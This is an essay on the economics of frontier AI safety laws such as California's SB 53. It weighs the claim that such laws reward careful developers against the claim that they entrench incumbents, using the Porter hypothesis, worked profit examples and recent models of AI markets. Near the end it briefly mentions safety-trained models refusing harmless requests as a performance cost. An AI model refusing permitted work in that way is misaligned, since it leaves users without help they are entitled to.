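# Does safety regulation favour careful AI developers or entrench incumbents?

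## The two claims and how to tell them apart

Safety regulation for frontier AI consists of laws meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws change what the companies that train the models spend, which affects competition among them, and people disagree about who benefits. One claim is that the rules favour careful developers, those that spend more on reducing the risks of their models than the law or their customers require, because the rules force less careful rivals to catch up. The other claim is that the rules entrench incumbents, because established companies can easily afford to comply and companies trying to enter the market cannot, which gives the incumbents lasting protection from new rivals.

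California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, attracted both claims within the same month. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill. It argued that competition might otherwise push developers to cut back their safety programmes, and that the bill would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic added that it and many other frontier developers already followed these practices. A company that already follows them loses little when the state requires its competitors to do the same. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, used the same phrase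 in a California State Senate press release, which describes SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw the opposite danger. Tech Policy Press quotes him crediting the law with some thoughtful provisions for start-ups, but objecting that it regulates how developers build the technology, which "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". Fortune (2025) also reported his warning that start-ups could face 50 different state regimes. Both sides have a commercial interest in the law, since Anthropic competes with the companies that it would make catch up, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups.

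### Who the developers are

The word "start-up" covers very different companies, and SB 53 applies to few of them. Under the definitions in the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses. The operations are the arithmetic steps that computers perform while adjusting the model to its training data, and their total is the model's training compute. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach the threshold. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds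 $500 million.

Few companies are that big. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Not all frontier models are American, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* lists one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor of a proposed federal law, who likewise describes its targets as a "handful of companies".

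All of these companies work upstream, meaning they build general-purpose models. Downstream firms adapt those models into products, such as a coding assistant or a tool for hospital records. Some companies do both. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, coding tools that compete with their own customers' products.

A start-up that builds on another company's model generally has no obligations under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The law's compliance costs can therefore keep a new company from reaching the frontier, but they can hurt downstream start-ups only indirectly, for instance if upstream firms raise prices or restrict access. Start-up lobbying often conflates these two effects. In June 2026, Axios reported on a round table sponsored by the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, where founders feared that new AI rules would leave the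 industry to the largest companies. One founder complained that compliance was impossible, but was referring to privacy laws. Another wanted access to frontier models before their public release. These may be real problems, but a frontier safety law did not cause the first and would not obviously worsen the second.

### The Porter hypothesis

The idea that a strict rule might help the companies it binds comes from environmental economics. In 1991, Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter published a one-page essay in *Scientific American* that many of his colleagues thought ridiculous, according to Pacific Standard's *Rules That Improve the Business Environment?* His central claim was that strict environmental rules "do not inevitably hinder competitive advantage against rivals" and often enhance it (quoted in Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011, *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*).

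Four years later, Porter and van der Linde (1995) made the argument more fully in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They argued that properly designed environmental standards can trigger innovation that partly or more than fully offsets the cost of complying, and they called these savings "innovation offsets". One of their cases is Dow Chemical, which had to close some of its wastewater evaporation ponds. Dow spent $250,000 redesigning the process, which reduced its use of caustic soda and saved $2.4 million a year. Economists replied that a firm would already have taken such a profitable step, and a single case is not enough to answer that objection.

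Porter and van der Linde offered five reasons why regulation might have this effect:

1. It signals to companies where they are probably wasting resources and what they could improve.
2. Rules that only demand information can raise awareness inside a company. Their example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which obliged more than 20,000 plants to report their releases of some 320 chemicals and often led to cuts that no rule had required.
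3. It reduces the uncertainty over whether an environmental investment will prove valuable.
4. It puts pressure on organisations that would otherwise stick to their habits.
5. It levels the playing field during the transition, so that no company can gain ground by skipping the investment while its rivals are making it.

They added a sixth purpose, conceding that innovation may not repay the cost of a rule that society still needs for a cleaner environment.

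The fifth reason is almost word for word the case that Anthropic and Wiener made for SB 53. The second also fits, since the law mostly requires developers to assess risks and publish what they find. The first is harder to apply to AI. Porter and van der Linde regard pollution as wasted material, so cutting it tends to save money, but a model's ability to help somebody build a weapon is not obviously a waste of anything the developer paid for.

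"The Porter hypothesis" soon came to mean several things. Jaffe and Palmer distinguished three versions in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), and most later research uses their labels.

The weak version is that regulation increases innovation aimed at meeting the rule, whether or not that innovation is profitable. Jaffe and Palmer reason that a rule adds a constraint. A firm that was already maximising its profit cannot do better under an extra constraint, so the new research must cost the firm more than it brings in. For AI, the weak version would mean that regulated developers do more safety research, such as developing better tests for dangerous capabilities. Chatterjee (2023) makes roughly this claim in *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, where he suggests, by analogy with his own research on dyes and chemicals, that regulation could expand "safe"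 innovation among the firms doing AI's more basic research.

The narrow version is that flexible rules that set outcomes prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe methods. A flexible AI rule might set a maximum level of risk and let developers work out how to stay below it, while a prescriptive rule would name the test they must run. SB 53 fits neither description neatly. Anthropic fairly praised it in December 2025 for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures, but the law does this by requiring disclosure and leaving the level of safety largely to the developer.

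The strong version, which made the hypothesis famous, holds that the innovation more than repays the cost of complying, so regulated firms end up with higher profits than they would have had without the rule. For AI developers, safety work would have to pay for itself, perhaps by making products more reliable or winning customers who had previously held back. Ambec and colleagues stress that Porter's hypothesis covers only well-designed rules and predicts a net gain in many cases, but not all.

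None of the three versions is quite the claim that regulation favours careful developers. Porter was mainly comparing domestic firms with foreign ones under laxer rules. If the strong version held for American AI law, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might all gain on DeepSeek while their positions relative to one another stayed the same. The link to careful developers comes from a footnote in which Jaffe and Palmer observe that firms which had already invested in pollution-reducing technology, or were better at complying, would prosper even under the weak version, because the rule raises their rivals' costs more than their own. So a careful developer can come out ahead even if regulation lowers the industry's total profits, and evidence against the strong version does not settle whether regulation favours careful developers.

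### Fixed costs and small firms

The entrenchment claim starts from fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with a firm's size. A developer has to write a safety framework, hire lawyers to check it and set up a system for reporting incidents whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If this costs $2 million a year, it takes up 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $50 million.

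The same arithmetic applies to McCune's worry about 50 state regimes. In the worst case, where every state imposed its own $2 million cost and no work for one state could be reused for another, the total would be $100 million, or 1% of the large company's revenue and twice the small one's. But the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI, so a developer can presumably reuse much of its paperwork.

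Lawmakers can also exempt small firms with a coverage threshold, a level of compute or revenue below which a rule does not apply. A California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the SB 53 bill to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set the threshold for its heaviest duties at $500 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $2 million cost is 0.4% of revenue. The company in the example, with $50 million in revenue, would be exempt from those duties but would still have the lighter ones if it had trained a frontier model.

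A heavier burden on entrants entrenches incumbents only if it makes some entrants give up or never start, and leaves incumbents facing less of a threat for years afterwards. If an entrant raises a little more money to cover the cost and carries on, the market is as open as before.

### Careful and incumbent are different things

Some careful companies are also large, but an established company can do the minimum on safety, and a new one can do far more than it has to. People on both sides tend to talk as if the careful companies and the large ones were the same. The table separates careful from careless developers and established from new ones, which gives four kinds. "Careless" here only means spending no more on safety than the law or customers require.

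| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | Gains under both claims | Gains if the rule favours care, loses if it entrenches |
| **Careless** | Loses if the rule favours care, gains if it entrenches | Loses under both claims |

A careful incumbent does well whichever claim is right, so its success after a new law is poor evidence for either. How careful entrants and careless incumbents fare is much better evidence.

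Incumbents do not all want the same rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that set Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. The bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Supporting a stricter bill does not prove that a company is careful, but a theory in which incumbents lobby as a bloc cannot explain this split.

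Both claims can be true of a single rule. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend 1% of its revenue on safety and to file reports costing $2 million a year. Careful developers already spend the 1%, while careless ones spend 0.2%. Incumbents have $10 billion in revenue and entrants have $50 million. The rule then costs the careful incumbent an extra 0.02% of revenue, the careless incumbent 0.82%, the careful entrant 4% and the careless entrant 4.8%. At each size the careful developer pays less than the careless one, as Anthropic's argument implies. Yet the careful entrant pays nearly five times the share that the careless incumbent does, which is McCune's complaint. If the reports cost $200,000 instead, the careful entrant's burden drops to 0.4%, while the careless incumbent's stays at about 0.8%. With these invented figures, the careful entrant bears the larger burden only when the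 reports cost more than about $400,000, so the details of a rule can decide which effect is larger.

### What would count as evidence

A larger rise in safety spending or research at regulated developers than at similar unregulated ones would support the weak version. Spending is an awkward measure, because a company can relabel old work as safety work once a law gives it a reason to. Testing the narrow version requires comparing flexible rules with prescriptive ones. Support for the strong version would require evidence that regulated developers made higher profits than they would have made without the rule.

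To show that a rule favours careful developers, one would check whether, among firms of similar size, profits and market share moved towards those that had spent more on safety before the rule. Earlier spending has to be used because, once the rule applies, every firm spends at least the required amount, and a careless developer that has just caught up looks much like a careful one.

If regulation entrenched incumbents, fewer companies would enter the market and more small ones would leave, careful ones included, and the incumbents' combined market share would stay higher for years. A short dip in entry while newcomers adjust would not be enough to show entrenchment. A low number of entrants would not be enough either, because the frontier was hard to reach before any of these laws existed. Lawfare points out that a few well-funded firms hold most of the large-scale computing power that training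 requires. Separating the effect of a law from the effect of expensive chips requires comparing outcomes over time or between places with and without the law, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

Companies' requests for regulation are weaker evidence than what regulation does to them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2 December 2026) quoted two Axios columnists who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were begging for limits because they did not trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. The site itself suggested that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors. Either motive would give a careful incumbent reason to make the same request.

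## Why a costly rule can raise a firm's profits

Companies sometimes ask for rules that will cost them money, and the simplest explanation is that they expect to earn it back. Most economists used to doubt that this could happen. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, argued against Porter and van der Linde that a profit-seeking firm would already have taken any profitable step, so a binding rule can only cost it money. Wagner (2003), in *The Porter Hypothesis Revisited*, illustrates the objection with a ten-dollar bill, which nobody will find on the ground because somebody else would already have picked it up.

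Palmer and colleagues accepted that a rule sometimes pays for itself, but they called such cases special and the savings minuscule. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for the United States in 1992, when pollution control cost $102 billion and produced less than $2 billion in offsetting savings. On those figures, companies recovered less than two cents of every dollar they spent, and Dow Chemical's wastewater ponds were a lucky exception.

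The objection assumes that the firm was already making its best choice and that nothing outside the firm changes, including what its competitors do. Some of Porter's defenders deny that managers choose so well. Others accept that they do, but point out that the rule also binds the firm's competitors.

### Managers who miss opportunities

Porter called it "Panglossian" to believe that firms always make the best choice. Ambec and colleagues describe several models in which a manager's interests differ from the company's. The manager may dislike risk, or resist any change that means more work. In a model by Ambec and Barla, the manager procrastinates. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 now and saves $150,000 next year, but the manager counts next year's money at half its value. The saving feels like $75,000, so the manager puts the repair off, and does the same next year. A $60,000 fine for leaving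 the repair undone, also due next year, would raise the benefit of acting to $210,000, which feels like $105,000. The manager would then make the repair, and the company would pay no fine and end up $50,000 better off.

In another of their models, managers know what a cleaner technology costs and owners don't. A manager who exaggerates the cost can keep the difference, as a bigger budget or an easier life. Regulation reduces how much the manager can keep, and the company gains if that saving exceeds the cost of complying.

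Even if managers do miss profitable steps, it is not obvious why a regulator would spot them. Ambec and colleagues raise this difficulty, and Porter answers that a rule can spread information and break habits even if the regulator doesn't know where the savings are. They also summarise work by the economist David Popp, which suggests that luck plays a large part. A few innovations save a great deal of money, but the average one doesn't repay the cost of the research. That would explain why case studies keep finding rules that paid for themselves while studies of whole economies find a net cost.

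This reply does little to support the idea that regulation favours careful developers. Wagner describes work by Gabel and Sinclair-Desgagné, who think low-cost improvements are most likely at firms that are far from best practice. If that holds for AI, the developers that had neglected safety most would have the most overlooked savings, and a rule that pushed them to look for those savings would help them more than their careful rivals.

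### Firms that gain only if they all move

A sensible manager may also turn down an improvement because it is profitable only if other firms make it too. Mohr (2002) models this situation in *Technical Change, External Economies, and the Porter Hypothesis*. In the model, many firms all use an old technology they have long experience with. A new technology is better at any given level of experience, but no firm has any experience with it. Firms learn from each other, so a firm's productivity depends on how much the whole industry has used a technology.

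Suppose the old technology yields 100 units per worker, and the new one yields 80 at first and 130 once the industry has learned to use it. A firm that switches alone drops to 80 and stays close to it, because one firm among many adds little to the industry's experience. So each firm rationally keeps the old technology. A pollution tax that favours the new technology makes all the firms switch at once. They start at 80, learn together, and end at 130 with less pollution than before.

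Mohr cautioned that a rule that raises output while cutting pollution can exist without being the best policy. Wagner explains that a more productive technology also raises the output society gives up for each unit of pollution it avoids, so the best policy might allow more pollution than before. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher profits either. Ambec and colleagues cite a model by Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw in which an emissions tax raises firms' average productivity by making them scrap old equipment, but their profits still fall.

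Safety testing for AI could resemble Mohr's new technology. If developers learn from one another's methods for finding dangerous capabilities, the first to invest in testing pays for knowledge the others can use, so each has a reason to wait.

André, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Strategic quality competition and the Porter Hypothesis*, reached a similar result without any learning. In their model, two firms each choose between making a standard product and a cleaner one, then compete on price. The table shows one firm's profit in each case, using invented figures that have the structure that produces the result.

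| | Rival makes the clean product | Rival makes the standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes the clean product** | 120 | 80 |
| **Firm makes the standard product** | 140 | 100 |

The firm earns more from the standard product whatever its rival does. It earns 140 instead of 120 if the rival makes the clean product, and 100 instead of 80 if the rival makes the standard one. The same is true for the rival, so both make the standard product and earn 100, although both would earn 120 if both made the clean one. A penalty of 30 on the standard product lowers the bottom row to 110 and 70. The clean product now earns more whatever the rival does, so both firms make it, earn 120, and pay no penalty. André and colleagues found that consumers can gain as well.

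A firm that made the clean product out of conviction, before any rule existed, would earn 80 while its rival earned 140. The penalty would raise the firm's profit to 120 and lower the rival's to the same amount. This is close to Anthropic's argument for a level playing field, and it doesn't assume that managers overlook savings.

The result depends a good deal on how firms compete and what the cleaner product costs to make. Osang and Nandy (2003), in *Environmental Regulation of Polluting Firms*, found the same trap in a model where two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Vertical Differentiation in a Cournot Industry*, adapted the model of André and colleagues to this kind of competition and assumed that both products cost the same to make. The firms then went clean without a rule. In the published version, Lambertini and Tampieri (2012) let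 the costs differ. The trap reappeared in some cases, but firms still went clean without a rule if the cost difference was not too large.

All this assumes that customers can see which product is cleaner. When they can't, they won't pay extra for it, and a firm that spends more on quality can't recover the money. *Strategic Effects and the Porter Hypothesis* (André, 2015) lists incomplete information among the conditions under which the Porter hypothesis can hold. It probably matters more for AI than for most products, since a customer who tries two chatbots learns almost nothing about which company tested better for rare and severe harms. A rule that gave customers reliable information could let a careful developer charge more for a safer product.

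The theory is weaker when the competition is between countries. Kriechel and Ziesemer (2009), in *The environmental Porter hypothesis*, modelled a domestic and a foreign firm racing to adopt a new technology, a race that leaves both with low profits. A small tax on the domestic firm until it adopts ensures that it goes first and raises its profits. A larger tax lowers them again, and any tax hurts the domestic firm if it was already certain to go first. Simpson and Bradford, whose model Wagner summarises, also constructed cases in which a stricter rule at home shifted profits away from a foreign firm, but they called the idea "extremely dubious as practical policy advice".

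Mohr and Saha (2008), in *Distribution of Environmental Costs and Benefits, Additional Distortions*, concluded that firms can benefit from regulation if there is any market failure besides the pollution itself. They also noted that firms can benefit even when the rule prompts no innovation. This can happen, for example, when the rule hurts someone else more. Mohr and Saha added that such cases would be hard to distinguish from the Porter hypothesis in data.

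### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a large firm usually does better by raising its competitors' costs than by predatory pricing, which was the main concern of antitrust law at the time. Predatory pricing means selling at a loss until competitors give up, in the hope of recovering the money later. Raising competitors' costs doesn't require that initial loss. It also works even if the competitors survive, because firms with higher costs produce less, and the large firm can then raise its price or sell more. It may also be cheap, as in their example of a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals while costing the firm that wanted it almost nothing.

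Raising competitors' costs can be profitable even when it raises the firm's own costs. Salop and Scheffman's example is the American antitrust case *Pennington*, as the economist Oliver Williamson analysed it. An industry-wide wage contract raised costs for everybody, but it hurt small firms more because they relied more on labour than the dominant firms did. According to Salop and Scheffman, the strategy is profitable if, at the output the dominant firm was already selling, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost. Raising competitors' costs pushes the price up very little if customers can easily do without the product.

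In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler had already explained why governments might supply such rules. He argued that industries generally seek out regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Companies organise and lobby because they have a lot at stake, while each customer loses too little to do the same.

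Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single interest, which fits AI badly when developers disagree about the same bill. Later work looked at conflicts within industries. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) cites a 1982 article by Sharon Oster, who used the example of brand-name drug makers. In the 1970s, these firms lobbied for regulation that would disadvantage makers of cheaper generics.

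R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this reasoning to AI in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*. It suggests that technology companies urge regulation because they understand how compliance costs affect market structure. That motive is plausible, but we can't tell why a rule would raise rivals' costs just from knowing that a company would gain from it. The reason matters a great deal, as a small example shows.

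### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 10 to make. Selling one more unit earns a firm its margin, the price minus the unit cost, but lowers the price of every unit it sells by 1. So each firm expands until its margin equals its output. Its profit is its margin times its output, which is then its margin squared.

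Adding the two firms' conditions together gives the price. If the unit costs are c₁ and c₂, then

price = (100 + c₁ + c₂) / 3.

With both costs at 10, the price is 40, each firm sells 30 and each earns 900.

A safety rule then raises the first firm's unit cost to 12 and the second's to 25. The price rises to 45.7. The first firm's margin grows from 30 to 33.7, so it sells 33.7 units and earns about 1,133. The second firm's margin shrinks to 20.7 and its profit to about 427. Neither firm has invented anything, and their combined profit has dropped from 1,800 to about 1,560, so the strong version of the Porter hypothesis fails for the industry. But the first firm earns 26% more than before, and customers pay for part of that gain through the higher price.

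The formula also shows when a firm gains. The price rises by a third of the two cost increases added together. A firm is better off if that is more than the increase in its own cost:

(own increase + rival's increase) / 3 > own increase,

which simplifies to

rival's increase > 2 × own increase.

In the example, the rival's cost rises by 15 and the firm's own by 2, so the condition holds easily. A rule that raises the rival's cost only somewhat more than the firm's own can still reduce the firm's profit. If the rival's cost rose by only 3, the price would rise by just 1.7 and the firm's profit would fall to 880. The required ratio is lower with more firms. In a market of six, a firm gains when its rivals' average cost increase is more than 1.2 times its own. A different demand curve or competition on price would change these multiples.

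### The careless rival and the small rival

That inequality does not depend on why the rival's cost rose. Suppose first that the rival is careless. The careful firm spends 5 per unit on safety, so its unit cost is 15 against the rival's 10. It earns 711 and the rival earns 1,003. If a rule makes the rival spend the same 5 per unit, both firms have a unit cost of 15 and each earns 803. The careful firm gains 92 because its rival no longer saves money by skipping safety work.

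Suppose instead that both firms are careful and each earns 803, but the first belongs to a large group and its rival is a start-up with one product. The rule requires a compliance check on every sale. The group already has software that does this at no extra cost, while the start-up must pay an outside firm 5 per unit. The start-up's profit drops to 625 and the first firm's rises to 900, a gain of 97.

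In both cases the rival's cost rises by 5, the price rises by 1.7 and the winner gains a little under 100. An economist who saw only prices and profits could not tell whether the rule had levelled the playing field or entrenched an incumbent. The careless rival spent the extra 5 on safety that had been missing, and would have avoided the increase if it had taken more care earlier. The start-up spent it on a check of a product that was already as safe as its competitor's, and would have avoided the increase if it had belonged to a bigger company.

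### When the cost is fixed

A fixed compliance cost works differently because it is not part of the formula for the price. If each firm has to pay 100 a year for compliance, each still sells 30 units at 40 but earns 800 instead of 900, so neither has a reason to want the rule.

That changes once the cost is high enough to remove a competitor. If the incumbent has a unit cost of 10 and the entrant has a unit cost of 40, the price is 50, and the incumbent earns 1,600 and the entrant 100. A fixed compliance cost of 50 keeps both in the market and reduces each firm's profit by 50. A fixed cost of 150 is more than the entrant earns, so it leaves or never starts. The incumbent then sells 45 units at a price of 55 and earns 1,875 after paying for compliance, which is 275 more than before the rule. If a coverage threshold exempts the entrant, the incumbent instead loses 150, so an incumbent that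 wanted protection would have good reason to resist one.

Hviid and Olczak showed that a firm can profit from raising everyone's fixed costs, even if the firms are identical and its own costs rise just as much, provided it is the one that stays in the market. It gains because fewer firms share the industry's profit and because weaker competition makes that profit larger. If two identical firms each earn 900, a fixed cost between 900 and 1,125 leaves room for only one, and the survivor earns more than it did before. A fixed cost above about 506 can be enough if the rival is convinced that the other firm will stay and produce as much as a monopolist would, because 506 is the most the rival could then earn before paying the cost. Hviid and Olczak argue that pushing for the cost can itself convince the rival, because a firm that planned to leave would not have bothered. In some cases, the less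 efficient firm is the one that stays.

They suspect that a higher fixed cost does more lasting damage to competition than a higher unit cost, because it is more likely to make firms leave the market and can permanently change the terms on which new firms enter. They also advise regulators to be wary when a company seems to argue against its own narrow interest.

Whether compliance costs have this effect depends on how much profit an entrant expects after its other costs. If an entrant expects to earn 900 before fixed costs and training its model costs 500, another 10 for safety paperwork will not stop it. If training costs 895, the same 10 turns an expected profit of 5 into a loss of 5, and the entrant stays out.

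## What models of the AI industry predict

AI companies supply one another as well as compete, so a rule for a start-up can change how much safety work the developer of its underlying model does. New developers may face less scrutiny than famous ones, and developers may be racing for a prize that only the first can win. Economists and computer scientists have recently modelled each of these situations. Their results differ on who gains from safety rules and whether the rules increase safety.

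### A developer and its customer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a general-purpose developer, G, and a specialist, D, which adapts G's model into a product. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for G's model, D's product or both. G and D then agree how to split the revenue. G builds a model with some safety, D adds more if it wants to or has to, and customers pay for the result. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

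Let g be the safety of G's model and s the safety of the finished product, so that D adds s − g. Customers pay r for each unit of safety, and G receives a fraction δ of what they pay. In the simplest version of the model, the profits are

G's profit = δ r s − c₁ g²

D's profit = (1 − δ) r s − c₂ (s − g)²

where c₁ and c₂ determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Because of the squares, each improvement costs more than the one before.

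Suppose customers pay 4 per unit of safety, the companies always split this equally, and c₁ and c₂ are both 1. Each company then receives 2 per unit of safety and does best by contributing 1 unit. The product has a safety of 2 and brings in 8, so each company gets 4, pays 1 and keeps 3. The table compares this outcome with those under four possible rules.

| Rule | G invests | D adds | Safety | G earns | D earns |
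|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 1.8 on D's product | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Floor of 2.2 on D's product | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| Floor of 1.1 on G's model | 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.99 | 3.2 |
| Floors of 1.1 on G's model and 2.2 on D's product | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

A floor of 1.8 on D alone makes the product less safe than it was without a rule. G used to invest because a safer product brought in more money. Now D has to reach 1.8 even if G does nothing, so G gives up a little revenue and saves its whole investment. D still earns 0.36, which is better than walking away. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, floors below 1.5 have no effect, floors between 1.5 and 2 lower safety to the floor, and floors a little above 2 raise it. They proved that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some floor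 below the unregulated level backfires. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of an application for clinical notes. Its maker does more safety work to meet the rule, but the supplier of the underlying model may do less, so the product could end up no safer.

The floor also shifts profit from D to G. D's profit falls from 3 to 0.36, so a legal bill of 0.5 would close it down, while G earns 20% more than before. Raising the floor to 2.2 makes the product safer but leaves D with no profit. If D is a start-up and G a large developer, a rule that binds only the large developer's customers produces something close to what critics of regulation fear. D is G's customer, though, so this isn't a case of raising rivals' costs.

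With floors on both companies, safety and both profits rise. A voluntary agreement to make the same investments would not have held, because once G had invested 1.1, D could earn 3.2 by adding only 1 unit, slightly more than the 3.19 it would earn by keeping the agreement. G would then earn 2.99, less than it earned without any agreement. The floors prevent D from backing out, so G can safely invest more. Floors of 2 on G's model and 4 on the product would raise each company's profit to 4, the most they can both earn, while floors of 3 and 6 would return both profits to 3. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

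All these gains depend on customers paying for safety. If they paid 1 per unit instead of 4, meeting the floors of 1.1 and 2.2 would earn each company 1.1 in revenue and cost it 1.21, and both would give up. Customers probably do pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult them. It is much less clear that they pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon, the kind of harm that frontier laws address.

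The example is also harsher than the full model because it fixes the split at one half. In the paper, the companies bargain over their shares after they know the rule, so a specialist facing a profit of 0.36 could demand a better deal. But Laufer and colleagues constructed a case in which a weak floor still backfires when the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit, and it also backfired in their simulations under three other bargaining rules.

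They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Safety floors backfired when they were just below the level of safety reached without regulation and fell mainly on the specialist. Both companies gained when the demands on them were roughly equal. Another set of simulations varied the cost of working on safety and performance together. In these, a rule for the specialist alone led the other company to invest only in performance and leave the safety work to the specialist.

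### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, came to a different conclusion. In this model, one upstream provider supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice, which costs the agency money, and training on more safety data makes this rarer. The provider does its safety training first and then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for sales.

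Each agency adds to the provider's work until further training would cost more than it saves. A minimum safety standard below that level changes nothing, because the agencies would meet it anyway. A higher minimum raises safety, and the provider never responds by investing less.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues assuming simple quadratic costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But the timing of the deal can explain it without any competition. Laufer's two companies agree on percentages before either invests, so G keeps the same percentage even if it leaves all the work to D. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, and a customer with a lot of safety work left to do will pay less for the model.

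The example with G and D illustrates this. Costs and what customers pay stay the same, but the companies now agree on a flat fee after G has invested. The fee gives G half of what D has left after paying for its own safety work. D now keeps everything customers pay for its own improvements, so it adds 2 units of safety instead of 1. G still invests 1, which brings safety to 3. D has 12 in revenue and 4 in costs, so it pays G half of the remaining 8. G earns 3 after its own costs, and D earns 4.

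A floor of 2.7 on D is 90% of the unregulated level here, as 1.8 was before. If G invested nothing, D would have to add all 2.7 units at a cost of 7.29, leaving only 3.51 to share. G would get about 1.76 instead of 3, so it keeps investing and safety stays at 3.

The backfiring disappears when the model assumes a different contract. Modelling can show that an argument is consistent and which facts it depends on, in this case whether a developer's income falls when it leaves safety work to its customers, but not how common each kind of contract is. A developer that sets a new price for each new model is probably closer to Tsoy's provider, and one with a long partnership and a fixed revenue share is closer to Laufer's G.

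Neither model includes the cost of paperwork, and Tsoy assumes that only the regulator pays for audits. The models therefore don't test the usual argument that regulation entrenches incumbents. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

Both models do provide a case for regulating the upstream developer. In Tsoy's model, the provider's training helps every agency, but because it negotiates with each one separately, it receives only part of what that training is worth to them. It may therefore invest too little even for the industry's own profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it more, but they have no way to do so. A moderate safety floor for the provider can then raise both safety and total profits. Agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales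 from its competitors.

In Tsoy's model of a single provider, a strict safety floor can drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy doesn't study entry, but the formulas suggest that a small provider would leave first, because the cost of safety training depends on how much data the provider uses, while its income grows with the number of customers. If each customer is worth 10 to the provider and the required training costs 60, a provider with 20 customers makes a profit of 140 and one with 5 loses 10. Paperwork costs affect small providers in the same way, but here the money goes on safety, so simplifying the paperwork would not help the smaller provider.

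### Entrants that face less scrutiny

In the models discussed so far, safety requirements burden entrants. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a case in which they help entrants, because they constrain the incumbent more. The public and regulators closely watch a company with hundreds of millions of users, so its model has to be quite safe to avoid damaging its reputation. A new company can release a less safe model without as much damage. If safety reduces performance somewhat, for instance because the model refuses harmless requests, the new company can offer a model that users prefer.

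In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, each company has a set of training examples and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest. Each company maximises performance without exceeding its own limit on unsafe behaviour, and the incumbent's limit is stricter than the entrant's. Users choose whichever company's AI model performs better. Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate how much data the entrant needs to match the incumbent.

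An entrant with no safety limit can succeed with a finite amount of data even if the incumbent has an infinite amount. More data reduces the errors that come from having seen too few examples, but some of the incumbent's examples train its model to give answers that users like less, and more data can't correct that. The entrant only needs enough data to make its own errors smaller than this lasting disadvantage.

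If the incumbent's data is finite, the entrant's advantage depends on how much the incumbent has. When the incumbent has little data, the entrant needs about as much. When the incumbent has more, the entrant's requirement grows roughly as the incumbent's data to the power of 0.75, based on a figure estimated from real language models. If the incumbent then collects 16 times as much data, the entrant needs only 8 times as much. Eventually, the entrant's requirement stops growing even if the incumbent collects more data.

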